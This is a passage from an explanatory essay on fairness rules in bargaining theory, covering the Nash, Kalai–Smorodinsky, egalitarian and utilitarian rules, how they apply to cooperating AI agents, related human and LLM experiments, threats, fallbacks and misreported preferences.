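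- The total is 4 + x, which is largest at x = 1. The utilitarian rule always uses scheme 1 and pays (4, 1).
- The payoffs are equal only at x = 0. The egalitarian rule always uses scheme 2 and pays (2, 2).
- The product is (2 + 2x)(2 − x) = 4 + 2x − 2x², which is largest at x = 1/2. The Nash rule flips a fair coin and pays (3, 1.5).
- The best hopes are 4 for A and 2 for B, so A must get twice as much as B. Solving 2 + 2x = 2(2 − x) gives x = 1/2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also pays (3, 1.5).

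Without a shared coin, the Nash rule doesn't single out either scheme, because the product of the gains is 4 in both. Neither does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because scheme 1 gives A the most it could gain and B half the most it could gain, and scheme 2 does the reverse. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules don't need a coin in this game.

Nash's example is a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine things and have no money. Each thing can go to either of them, so there are 512 possible allocations. Under the Nash rule, Bill gets a pen, a toy and a knife, and gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so the utilitarian rule would leave it with Bill. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, for a larger total but a smaller product.

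### Five axioms

Economists usually defend a rule by the axioms it satisfies, which are general properties a good rule should have. The two-scheme game and a few other small games can illustrate the main axioms.

*Efficiency* means that the rule picks only efficient outcomes. The egalitarian rule satisfies only a weaker version. Suppose A can get at most 2, and B can get up to 5 without reducing A's payoff. The egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), so B gets 3 less than it could have.

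*Symmetry* means the parties get equal payoffs whenever swapping them would leave the problem unchanged. Two people dividing a dollar, with nothing to tell them apart, should get 50 cents each. The utilitarian rule needs a tie-breaker to reach this result because every division of the dollar gives the same total payoff.

*Indifference to units* means that changing the units of one party's payoffs doesn't change the scheme or the odds the rule picks. Suppose we count B's payoffs in half-units, so that the two schemes' payoffs become (4, 2) and (2, 4). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give the schemes even odds. The egalitarian rule switches from scheme 2 to even odds, and the utilitarian rule no longer prefers scheme 1 because both totals are now 6.

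*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that if the rule picks some outcome from a list, it still picks that outcome after we remove others. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, illustrate this with a diner who has chosen steak over roast beef and then hears that there is also shrimp. The diner might switch to shrimp but would hardly switch to roast beef. The axiom looks less obvious when two diners must order the same dish. Suppose one ranks the dishes steak, roast beef, shrimp and the other ranks them in the opposite order. They might settle on roast beef, the natural compromise, if all three dishes are available, but on steak if shrimp is off the menu.

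*Monotonicity* means that a party does not lose when its opportunities grow and the other party's highest possible payoff stays the same. Suppose two firms, A and B, can choose between payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), or use a shared lottery to choose among them. The Nash rule selects (7.5, 7.5). Then a new scheme that pays (10, 7) becomes available. Whatever A gets, B could now get at least as much as before, and A's highest possible payoff is still 10. But the Nash rule switches to (10, 7), so B loses 0.5 even though its options have expanded. The utilitarian rule does the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules instead mix the new scheme with (0, 10) and give each firm about 7.7 on average.

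The table follows Kıbrıs's survey.

| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weaker version | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | with an even tie-breaker |
| Indifference to units | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes | yes, ties aside |
| Monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |

### Why Nash's axioms leave only one rule

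Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms. It violates monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy all five. For two parties the proof is short:

1. Measure payoffs from the fallback, and choose units so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). A rule that is indifferent to units allows this.
2. No available outcome can now have a total above 2. If one did, the parties could mix a little of it with (1, 1) and get a product above 1, which is supposed to be the maximum.
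3. Now imagine a larger, symmetric problem that includes all the available outcomes and others with totals of up to 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the rule must pick (1, 1) there.
4. Cross off the outcomes that were not really available. (1, 1) is still on the list, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must pick it in the original problem as well.

In the two-scheme game, step 1 divides A's payoffs by 3 and B's by 1.5. The schemes become (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3), which are mirror images, so the proof doesn't need its last step. Any rule that is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by units must choose between the two schemes by a fair coin flip, which is why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same result here.

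Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity and again found that only one rule satisfies all the conditions. If units are chosen so that each party's best hope is 1, their rule picks the largest equal gains available, (k, k). The proof starts with a smaller problem that contains only the fallback, (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and mixtures of these. This problem is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the conditions must pick (k, k). Adding the other outcomes back leaves both best hopes at 1, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than k. Neither can get more than k unless the other gets less, so the choice stays at (k, k).

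If we drop symmetry from Nash's list, we get a family of weighted rules that maximise g_A^p × g_B^(1 − p), where p is A's bargaining power. In the two-scheme game, the weighted rule uses scheme 1 with probability 3p − 1. Setting p to 1/2 gives the fair coin, 2/3 gives scheme 1 every time, and 1/3 gives scheme 2 every time. A drafter could therefore tilt the split by adjusting p, which looks innocuous.

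The Nash rule also has support that doesn't depend on the axioms. Kıbrıs reports a 1986 proof by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that when two bargainers alternate offers and both become very patient, the deal they reach approaches Nash's outcome. Equally patient developers would therefore expect a standard that prescribes the Nash rule to give them about the same result as negotiating each case, without the negotiation. A developer that expects to outwait its rivals has less reason to accept the standard.

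### A program that carries a rule

A cooperation scheme can include a fairness rule instead of a fixed list of outcomes. Its program would work roughly like this:

1. Take the payoffs and fallbacks for the task from a description that both programs share.
2. Compute the outcome that the rule picks. For the Nash rule in the two-scheme game, this is a fair coin flip between the schemes.
3. Read the other program and check that it will play its part in the same outcome.
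4. If it will, play the agreed part. If not, switch to a response that makes refusal unprofitable.

The check has to cover what the other program does as well as what it computes, because a program could calculate (3, 1.5) correctly and then insist on scheme 1. The response to non-compliance can be mild. If each Nash program responds by insisting on its own firm's favourite scheme, refusing to comply gets firm A at most 2 instead of 3, and firm B at most 1 instead of 1.5.

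Comparing outcomes instead of program texts also makes the scheme less fragile. A Nash program and a Kalai–Smorodinsky program would cooperate in the two-scheme game, because both select the fair coin. They would not cooperate in the case of the firms with the new invention, because they select different outcomes there.

Stastny and colleagues describe a version for agents that learn by trial and error and can watch each other's moves but not read each other's code. They define a norm as a set of compliant ways to play, a test for violations and a set of punishments. Their algorithm trains one policy to maximise the welfare measure the developer chooses and another to punish, and it switches to the second when it detects a violation. They adapted it from a 2017 algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich that always maximised the total payoff. Anyone who used the original algorithm in the two-scheme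 game would have adopted the utilitarian rule and its 4 to 1 split without choosing a fairness rule.

### Do people follow the axioms?

Nydegger and Owen ran an early test with sixty male students, who bargained face to face in pairs. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar with one player limited to 60 cents. All ten again split it equally, which is still the division the Nash rule gives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the limited player only 37.5 cents, because the most that player could get is lower.

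The last ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. Any rule that is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by the units used to measure payoffs gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to the first and 30 cents to the second. All ten pairs gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so each player got 40 cents. Each pair therefore earned 80 cents in total, less than the 90 cents from dividing the chips equally or the 120 cents from giving them all to the first player. Nydegger and Owen concluded that the students had put equality ahead of the total.

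This result may be a flawed test of Nash's theory, which is about utility rather than money, because the students' utilities may not have risen in line with their cents. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf designed in 1979 to avoid this problem. Their players divided the tickets in a lottery. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0, the player's utility equals the player's share of the tickets, however the player feels about money or risk.

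In two of the games, each player's prize was $1. In the other two, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. In one game of each kind, one player could take at most 60% of the tickets. The Nash rule divides the tickets equally in all four games. When the prizes are unequal, equalising the expected money would require giving 75% of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize.

When players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally in every game. When they knew both prizes and there was no limit, the player with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average, roughly two thirds of the way from Nash's division to one that gives both players equal money. The 60% limit made little difference when the prizes were equal, and the restricted player got about 49% of the tickets, while Kalai–Smorodinsky predicts 37.5%.

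All four rules depend only on payoffs, so they treat two disputes with the same payoffs in the same way, whatever the parties are dividing. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, however, players who could see both prizes made different deals when the prizes were equal than when they were unequal, although the utilities were the same. Players who couldn't see both prizes divided the tickets equally, but this is weak support for Nash, since they may simply have been splitting the items they were given to divide. Roth and Malouf found in their 1982 follow-up that indifference to units could fail with partial information too. Programs that read each other's code are more like the players who saw both prizes, at least if the code reveals what each side stands to gain.

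Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested more axioms on more people. Their 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, played chicken farmers. In each round, two farmers had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, using chat messages and offers, and earned real money for the eggs. The twelve kinds of round differed in how many eggs each farmer's hens laid, how much tax each farmer paid, and how many hens each would get without a deal.

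The results largely supported efficiency and symmetry. About 86% of the pairs reached a deal, and 99% of the deals used all the hens. In the symmetric round, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. The results also largely supported independence of irrelevant alternatives, since a tax on earnings beyond the usual deal had little effect. When the tax cut into the usual deal, the taxed farmer ended up with less, as monotonicity requires. But the deals again violated indifference to units. When one farmer's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common deal gave that farmer 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same.

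Some farmers even accepted less than their fallback, the amount they would have earned without a deal. In one round, the favoured farmer's fallback was 180 and the other's was 30. More than half of the deals in that round left someone below their fallback, and some pairs settled on 100 each. Theorists had ruled out deals below the fallback from the start, and Kalai and Smorodinsky called them "impossible". But farmers would give up only so much money for equality, and no pair agreed to equal pay in a round where it would have cost the favoured farmer 62% of the fallback.

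Navarro and Veszteg then compared the deals with the predictions of several rules. One rule, deal-me-out, gives the parties equal payoffs unless this would leave one party below its fallback. In that case, that party gets exactly its fallback and the other gets the rest.

| Rule | Average distance from actual deals | Deals that match exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 15.2 | 24% |
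| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal payoffs | 20.6 | 46% |

People in all three experiments leaned towards equal money when they could see what the other side would earn. In the two-scheme game, this tendency favours scheme 2 over the Nash outcome of 3 and 1.5. The experiments involved students dividing small sums, and companies may care much less about equality. But if users share the students' preference for equal money, they could object to an agent that follows the Nash rule.

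In 64% of the pairs of farmers who failed to reach a deal, the farmer with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even though the other's opening offer was better than that fallback. Agents that follow a bargaining rule could avoid such breakdowns, but only if the people they act for don't override them.

### How AI agents divide gains

There is less evidence on AI agents, and little of it measures how close their deals come to a particular rule. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of purpose-built statistical agents. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately valued each of the other colours at between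 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the best language model, GPT-4o, achieved 62%. The statistical agents did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions. They made selfish offers that the others often rejected. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of it usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often. So two kinds of agent can create a similar surplus while bargaining very differently.

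The models date from May 2024 and are far behind current ones. The experiment also never mixed the groups, so it can't show who would have profited if GPT-4o had traded with the statistical agents. Generous offers are harmless among copies of the same model, but a selfish counterpart could exploit them. Qian and colleagues also cite an experimental marketplace by Imas and co-authors, in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The deals varied more than when people negotiated in person, so agents guided by people's prompts don't seem to converge on a common rule.

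In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) build the bargaining rule into a diffusion model, the type of system best known for generating images, which they trained to propose a division of the gains. In the last steps of generating a proposal, a correction pushes it towards the Nash outcome and away from any division that would leave a party below its fallback. All of the model's proposals respected the fallbacks. On artificial problems, it scored 99.45% on a measure of closeness to the Nash optimum. On two collections of real human negotiations, CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, it scored 54% and 89%, 20 to 60 percentage points better than similar models without the correction.

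This system proposes payoffs rather than negotiating, but it shows that developers can build in a rule even when they can't list every efficient outcome. Singh and colleagues want the correction because models trained on human dialogues copy human failings, such as fixating on the first offer or accepting a deal too early. Some of those failings are surely mistakes. But the farmers in Paris and Tokyo departed from the Nash outcome in a consistent direction, towards equal pay, and many gave up money to do so. A correction that treats every departure from Nash as an error would remove this preference along with the mistakes.

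Roth and Malouf's lottery games would be a good way to test whether current models follow the Nash rule or the human preference for equal money. Models that divided the tickets equally whether or not they knew both prizes would be following the Nash rule more closely than people do. Models that shifted tickets to the player with the smaller prize would have picked up the human preference.

### Agreeing on a rule before the games are known

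The main attraction of a fairness rule as a standard is that developers can adopt it before they know which games their agents will play. A developer choosing between scheme 1 and scheme 2 knows which one benefits it more. If it instead has to choose a rule for millions of future deals, such as maximising the product of the parties' gains or maximising their total, it may have little idea which would benefit it more.

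Averaging over many games should shorten the negotiations, because it narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and conceding that prolongs a war of attrition. If the developers' agents took each role equally often, each developer would average 2.5 under the utilitarian rule, 2.25 under the Nash rule and 2 under the egalitarian rule, so both would prefer the utilitarian rule.

A rule also covers cases that nobody foresaw when writing the standard. When a new kind of deal appears, the programs can compute an outcome at once, whereas developers with a fixed list of schemes would have to negotiate again. A rule is also harder to bias towards one company, because a change that helps the company in one game may hurt it in the next.

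A party can accept an axiom in the abstract and then reject what it implies. Few people would object to the principle that units of measurement should not affect a fair deal. Applying it to the poker chips gives one player 60 cents and the other 30, but all ten pairs chose a different split. Monotonicity also sounds harmless, but a rule that satisfies it along with efficiency, symmetry and independence of units must give the player with the 60-cent limit only 37.5 cents, even though the limit still allowed an equal split.

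The simpler rules also give awkward results in some cases. Suppose scheme 1 gave 100 to A and 1.9 to B, while scheme 2 still gave 2 to each. The egalitarian rule would select scheme 2, so A would lose 98 for B to gain 0.1. The utilitarian rule depends only on the total. If scheme 1 instead gave 4.1 to A and nothing to B, the rule would select it over scheme 2 because its total is 0.1 higher.

A developer that meets such a case after signing up can change its agents' code or press for an exception, and if exceptions multiply, the rule will decide few deals. In a 1957 passage that Navarro and Veszteg quote, the mathematician Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa advised testing an axiom on concrete cases, especially ones where it "leads to peculiar outcomes". To find such cases before adopting a rule, developers could run each candidate on a large set of sample deals.

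But each developer would also learn from the samples which rule benefits it most. A company that mostly sells would see how sellers fare under each rule, and would have a reason to hold out for the one that favours sellers. The test works best on deals that are realistic enough to expose a bad rule but where each company is unsure which side it will be on.

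## The fallback and the utility scale that every fairness rule needs

A fairness rule uses only the numbers that someone gives it. Suppose firm A finds another use for its agent, worth 2 to A if it reaches no deal with firm B. The two schemes are still worth the same to each firm, and A won't use the new option if the firms agree, but the fallback changes from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

| Rule | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (2, 0) |
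|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3, 1.5 | 4, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3, 1.5 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | 3.33, 1.33 |
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

The utilitarian rule ignores the fallback, but both it and the egalitarian rule need a common unit for the two firms' payoffs. All four rules also need honestly reported payoffs and a settled list of options. Developers who have agreed on a rule can therefore continue their old dispute by arguing about its inputs.

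### What would happen without a deal?

The simplest fallback is that the firms do no business and get (0, 0). Another is that each firm gets its minimax value, the payoff it can secure whatever the other does, which is 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. With this second fallback, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give (3, 1.5), but the egalitarian outcome moves from (2, 2) to about (2.44, 1.78).

A third candidate for the fallback is an equilibrium of the game played without any agreement. One equilibrium of the two-scheme game again gives the firms 4/3 and 2/3, and the other two are the outcomes where both firms choose the same scheme. A can argue that both firms would have ended up at scheme 1 anyway, which would make the fallback (4, 1), and no other outcome gives both firms at least that much. B can argue just as well for scheme 2 and a fallback of (2, 2). Arguing over the fallback then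 repeats the firms' original dispute over which scheme to use.

A different weakness of minimax values is that they ignore what a player would lose by carrying out a threat. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, illustrate this with a game in which only player 1 has a choice. "Up" pays each player $1. "Down" pays player 2 nothing, and pays player 1 either $1 or −$100, depending on the version. In both versions player 1 can secure $1 and player 2 can secure nothing, so splitting the surplus equally from those values gives them $1.50 and $0.50. But in the second version player 1 would have to lose $101 to deprive player 2 of $1, so the threat gives player 2 little reason to pay. The folk theorem also treats the two versions alike, because it uses only the minimax values and the feasible payoffs.

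### Why the fallback rewards threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the bargaining problem to cases where threats matter. Each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the Nash rule then divides the gains over the outcome those choices would produce. Each party therefore chooses its fallback action for its effect on the bargain.

In the two-scheme game, every efficient outcome satisfies A's payoff + 2 × B's payoff = 6. With a fallback of (a, b), the Nash rule gives A

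3 + a/2 − b,

provided the result lies between 2 and 4. Lowering its own fallback by 1 costs A only 0.5, while lowering B's by 1 earns A a full 1. A threat that would cost each firm 1 therefore raises A's payoff from 3 to 3.5 and cuts B's from 1.5 to 1.25, without A ever carrying it out.

A threat can even leave its target worse off than if the parties had never negotiated. Treutlein (2023) gives an example in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate. The example amounts to a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra move for player 2.

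| | 2 cooperates | 2 defects | 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In ordinary play, both players defect and get 3 each. With that as the fallback, the Nash rule gives each player 4. But if player 2 threatens to punish, the fallback becomes −3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and the rule then gives player 1 only 2.5 while player 2 gets 4.75.

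Treutlein has two objections to using threats as the fallback. The threatening party must be able to commit to an action it would not want to carry out, and rational agents should refuse to reward coercion. The first objection is weak in program games, because player 2 can write the punishment into its program and let player 1 read it. The second is more persuasive, but a program that ignores threats must be able to distinguish them from genuine outside options. As Treutlein notes, what counts as extortion depends on which outcome we treat as the default, and the parties disagree about that.

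### The coco value and a kinder fallback

If the parties can pay each other and value every dollar equally, the best-known theories that let parties choose their threats all give the same answer. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to compute it, and their name for it is the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value. Let X and Y be the two players' payoffs in each cell of the table. Player 1 gets

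the largest value of (X + Y)/2, plus the minimax value of the game with payoffs (X − Y)/2.

The first term is half of the largest total. The second is a transfer to whichever player would win a contest to do better than the other.

Their example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Seller 1 earns $3 per customer and seller 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without cooperation, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The best total is $680, with seller 1 at the beach and seller 2 at the airport, and half of that is $340. In the contest, both would go to the beach, where seller 1's advantage is ($300 − $100)/2 = $100. The coco value therefore gives seller 1 $340 + $100 = $440 and seller 2 $340 − $100 = $240, and seller 1 pays seller 2 $160 to reach it.

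If the payoffs in the two-scheme game are in money, each firm gets 2.5, half of the largest total, because B can hold A's advantage to zero by using scheme 2. If A could also reduce B's payoff by 2 at no cost to itself, A's advantage would rise to 1 and the split would become 3.5 and 1.5. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022) warns in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. A player who finds a costless action that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman later proposed a value for any number of players that also reflects the players' ability to make threats.

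Diffractor traces the problem to one of the coco value's axioms, that having more options never lowers a player's value. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers drive straight at each other, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because the other has to swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes that driver worse off, so Diffractor would drop the axiom.

But Kalai and Kalai have a good reason for keeping the axiom. Suppose two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. The coco value gives each of them 3, even if one neighbour's sprinkler is broken. If having a broken sprinkler instead guaranteed a neighbour 5, each would have a reason to break their own before the other did. Dropping the axiom can therefore encourage parties to destroy useful tools, although keeping it encourages them to acquire weapons.

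As an alternative, Diffractor tentatively suggests starting from a correlated equilibrium and splitting any remaining surplus equally. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal tells each party what to do, and nobody gains by disobeying. A's costless way to hurt B now has no effect, because A would always do better by trying to match B's scheme. However, there are usually many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. In the two-scheme game with money, A gets 4 if the fallback is scheme 1 and 2.5 if it is scheme 2.

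One commenter on the post suggests using whatever happens when bargaining fails as the fallback, but points out that nobody observes this if the parties always agree. A practice run may help. Kalai and Kalai imagine two professional wrestlers competing for $1,000, with a $500 bonus to share if they put on a good show. Staging the match would earn them $750 each, but they disagree about who would win a real fight. They can hold a practice bout and agree that the loser will pay the winner $500. Developers could likewise simulate a market in which their agents have no agreement, though each developer would want to choose the simulation.

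### Whose unit counts?

A utility scale describes how strongly one party prefers some outcomes to others. Halving all of firm A's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, so we can't determine from the two firms' preferences alone whether one unit of utility for A matters as much as one unit for B. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both depend on this comparison.

| A's utilities multiplied by | Payoffs of the two schemes | Utilitarian rule | Egalitarian rule |
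|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | scheme 1 | scheme 2 |
| 1/2 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | indifferent | even mixture |
| 1/4 | (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) | scheme 2 | scheme 1 |

Scaling down A's utility numbers has opposite effects under the two rules. A's gains count for less in the total, but a rule that equalises gains gives A more because A's measured gains are smaller. A drafter can get any mixture of the schemes from the egalitarian rule by choosing the multiplier.

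One response is to use only rules whose outcomes don't depend on the units of utility, such as Nash's. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a standard microeconomics textbook's claim that the Nash solution "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities", and asks whether this is true. There is some reason to doubt it because, as Treutlein explains, any efficient outcome also maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The Nash outcome of (3, 1.5) maximises such a sum only if one unit of B's utility counts as much as two of A's. A defender can reply that this exchange rate follows from the available options and that nobody chose it as a judgement about whose welfare matters more, but the rule still distributes the gains as if someone had.

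Another response is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does using the best outcome each party could hope for. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend a scale on which everyone's utilities have the same variance, because under certain assumptions it gives all parties equal voting power. Treutlein objects that maximising the total on this scale can make a party worse off than having no agreement. In Treutlein's example, two players get (0, 0) if each acts alone, and the other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Across these four outcomes, both players' utilities already have the same variance. The largest total comes from (−1, 3), so player 1 would do better to refuse.

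Standard scales also depend on which outcomes we include. Suppose we divide each firm's utilities by the gap between its best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is 0 for both firms, the two schemes tie under the utilitarian rule. If we then add a useless third scheme that gives A a utility of −4 and B a utility of 0, A's range doubles, its gains count half as much, and the rule selects scheme 2.

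Measuring gains in money gives everyone a common unit and makes it meaningful to call two gains equal, which Treutlein thinks it is not for arbitrary utilities. But a dollar may matter much more to a household than to a large retailer, so counting every dollar equally is also a distributive choice. Under the utilitarian rule, it tends to favour the richer party. If money matters a quarter as much to A as to B, for example, the table's last row applies, and the rule selects scheme 2 instead of scheme 1.

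### Misreported preferences

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that bargainers know each other's preferences, so neither can mislead the other. Suppose instead that the rule relies on what the firms report, and A claims that scheme 2 is worth only 1 to it rather than 2. If B is honest, the Nash rule now uses scheme 1 five sixths of the time, and A's true average payoff rises from 3 to about 3.67. The same lie raises A's payoff from 3 to 3.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and from 2 to 2.5 under the egalitarian rule. A gains nothing by lying this way under the utilitarian rule, which already favours A, but B could get scheme 2 by claiming that it is worth 4 to it.

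If B replies to A's lie by halving its reported value for scheme 1, the Nash rule again selects an even coin flip. Larger lies can prevent a deal. If A reports a value of −5 for scheme 2 and B reports −3 for scheme 1, no mixture appears to leave both firms at or above their fallback of 0.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed such reporting as a game. Two agents each choose a utility function to report, and a bargaining rule uses the reports to divide several goods between them. For a large class of rules, the equilibria in which both agents report linear utilities lead to the same set of divisions, roughly those the agents could have reached by starting with equal shares and trading at market prices. Strategic reporting might therefore remove much of the difference between the rules developers argue over.

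The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 is less encouraging. Kalai and Kalai explain it with a manufacturer who privately knows the cost of an item and a distributor who privately knows what it will sell for. In general, no negotiating procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the sale price exceeds the cost. The manufacturer has a reason to overstate the cost, and the distributor has a reason to understate the sale price. Sometimes the claimed cost is then higher than the claimed sale price, and they miss a profitable deal.

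Kalai and Kalai avoid this result by assuming that both sides can observe the real cost and revenue afterwards. The two sides then split the actual profit equally. If the item costs $40 and sells for $70, each gets $15. A manufacturer who claims a cost of $60 still gets $15, because the payment depends on the true cost, and one who claims $80 loses the sale. This works for costs that can be documented. It would not work for a piece of art, because one side may never be able to verify what the art is worth to the other, as Kalai and Kalai acknowledge.

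A party might also benefit from appearing more than once. Treutlein considers three players dividing a surplus of 1, two of whom have the same goal. The Nash rule gives that goal two thirds of the surplus, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it half. Treutlein counts this in the Nash rule's favour, since two players share the goal. But if one company could register two agents as separate parties, it could use the Nash rule to get a larger share.

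### Releasing a model that nobody uses

Parties can also change the list of options. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies what happens when a new language model becomes available to two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model to act for them. A regulator chooses the market's rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages and how many rounds they have, to maximise either fairness or efficiency.

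The payoffs come from GLEE, an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games in which 13 models bargained over a sum, negotiated a sale or tried to persuade a buyer. Shapira and colleagues computed the equilibrium choices of models for every set of two or more models under every set of rules. They then added one more model at a time and let the regulator choose again, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each objective.

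In one bargaining example, four models are available and the regulator wants an equal split. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. When Gemini 1.5 Pro also becomes available, Alice would switch to it under the old rules, giving her 0.51 and Bob 0.40. The regulator therefore chooses new rules under which each agent knows how patient the other is. Neither person uses Gemini 1.5 Pro under these rules, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Like A's unused outside option, the model changes the split because someone would otherwise use it.

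In many comparisons, the new model made one person better off and the other worse off. Depending on the game and the objective, up to about three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples, in which the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model raised this share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness objective, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with an efficiency objective. The regulator does not always ban the new model, because banning a different one and changing the rules may score better. The effect became rarer once the regulator could ban many models.

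These percentages show that the effect is possible with real models' behaviour, but not how often companies could exploit it. Shapira and colleagues did not model developers' decisions to release a model, and their count includes cases where the person who benefits is not the one the developer would want to benefit. It also includes changes in payoffs of any size. The regulator picks the rule with the highest estimated score, so small errors in the estimates could cause some of the switches between rules with nearly equal scores. The newest of the 13 models dates from February 2025.

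### What code can reveal about preferences

Reading a program can settle some of these questions. If its code contains a utility function and a lowest acceptable price, the other side can see both and check whether the program would carry out a threat. But the code shows only the preferences the program acts on. If a user would pay $100 for something but tells the agent to walk away above $80, the agent can follow that instruction faithfully and pass every inspection of its code. Readable code also gives the user a reason to understate the limit, since a seller who could see the true figure would ask for $100.

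A developer could go further and train an agent that really does value scheme 2 at only 1. Inspecting the agent would confirm this preference, even though the developer created it for the negotiation. A commenter on Diffractor's post raises this problem for fallbacks based on equilibria, which give agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. If the agent is a large neural network, its preferences may not be written anywhere that the other side can read.

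Even complete and honest copies of both utility functions would not show how to compare A's units with B's, or which of several equilibria would follow if the talks failed. A standard can specify both, for example by measuring gains in money and using a published market price as the fallback. That leaves less room for lies and threats, but the developers must then agree on the price and the unit, knowing which developer each choice favours.

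## When parties follow different fairness rules

Developers can agree on the payoffs, the fallback and the units and still choose different rules for dividing the gains. In the two-scheme game, suppose firm A's agent follows the utilitarian rule and firm B's agent follows the egalitarian rule. A's agent uses scheme 1 and B's uses scheme 2, so both firms get nothing, even though both developers tried to be fair.

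Stastny and colleagues define normative disagreement as what occurs when developers separately train agents to maximise inconsistent welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula for scoring outcomes, such as the sum of the parties' payoffs. A reasonable one favours efficient outcomes and treats the parties alike.

Two different rules don't always conflict. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, for example, agree in the two-scheme game.

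### Disagreement, cheating and self-interest

A party cheats when it departs from an agreed outcome to gain at the other's expense, as a defector does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither firm in the two-scheme game gains when they choose different schemes, so a firm that insists on its own scheme is not cheating in this sense.

An agent that uses scheme 1 on firm A's behalf may be following the utilitarian rule or acting out of self-interest, since scheme 1 gives A 4 and firm B only 1. The two kinds of agent behave identically as long as they act for A, but they would differ if the firms swapped roles. In B's position, a utilitarian agent would still use scheme 1, while a self-interested agent would switch to scheme 2. An agent's code may show whether it adds up both firms' payoffs or considers only its own firm's. It will not show whether A's developer chose the utilitarian rule because it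 seemed fair or because it gives A 4.

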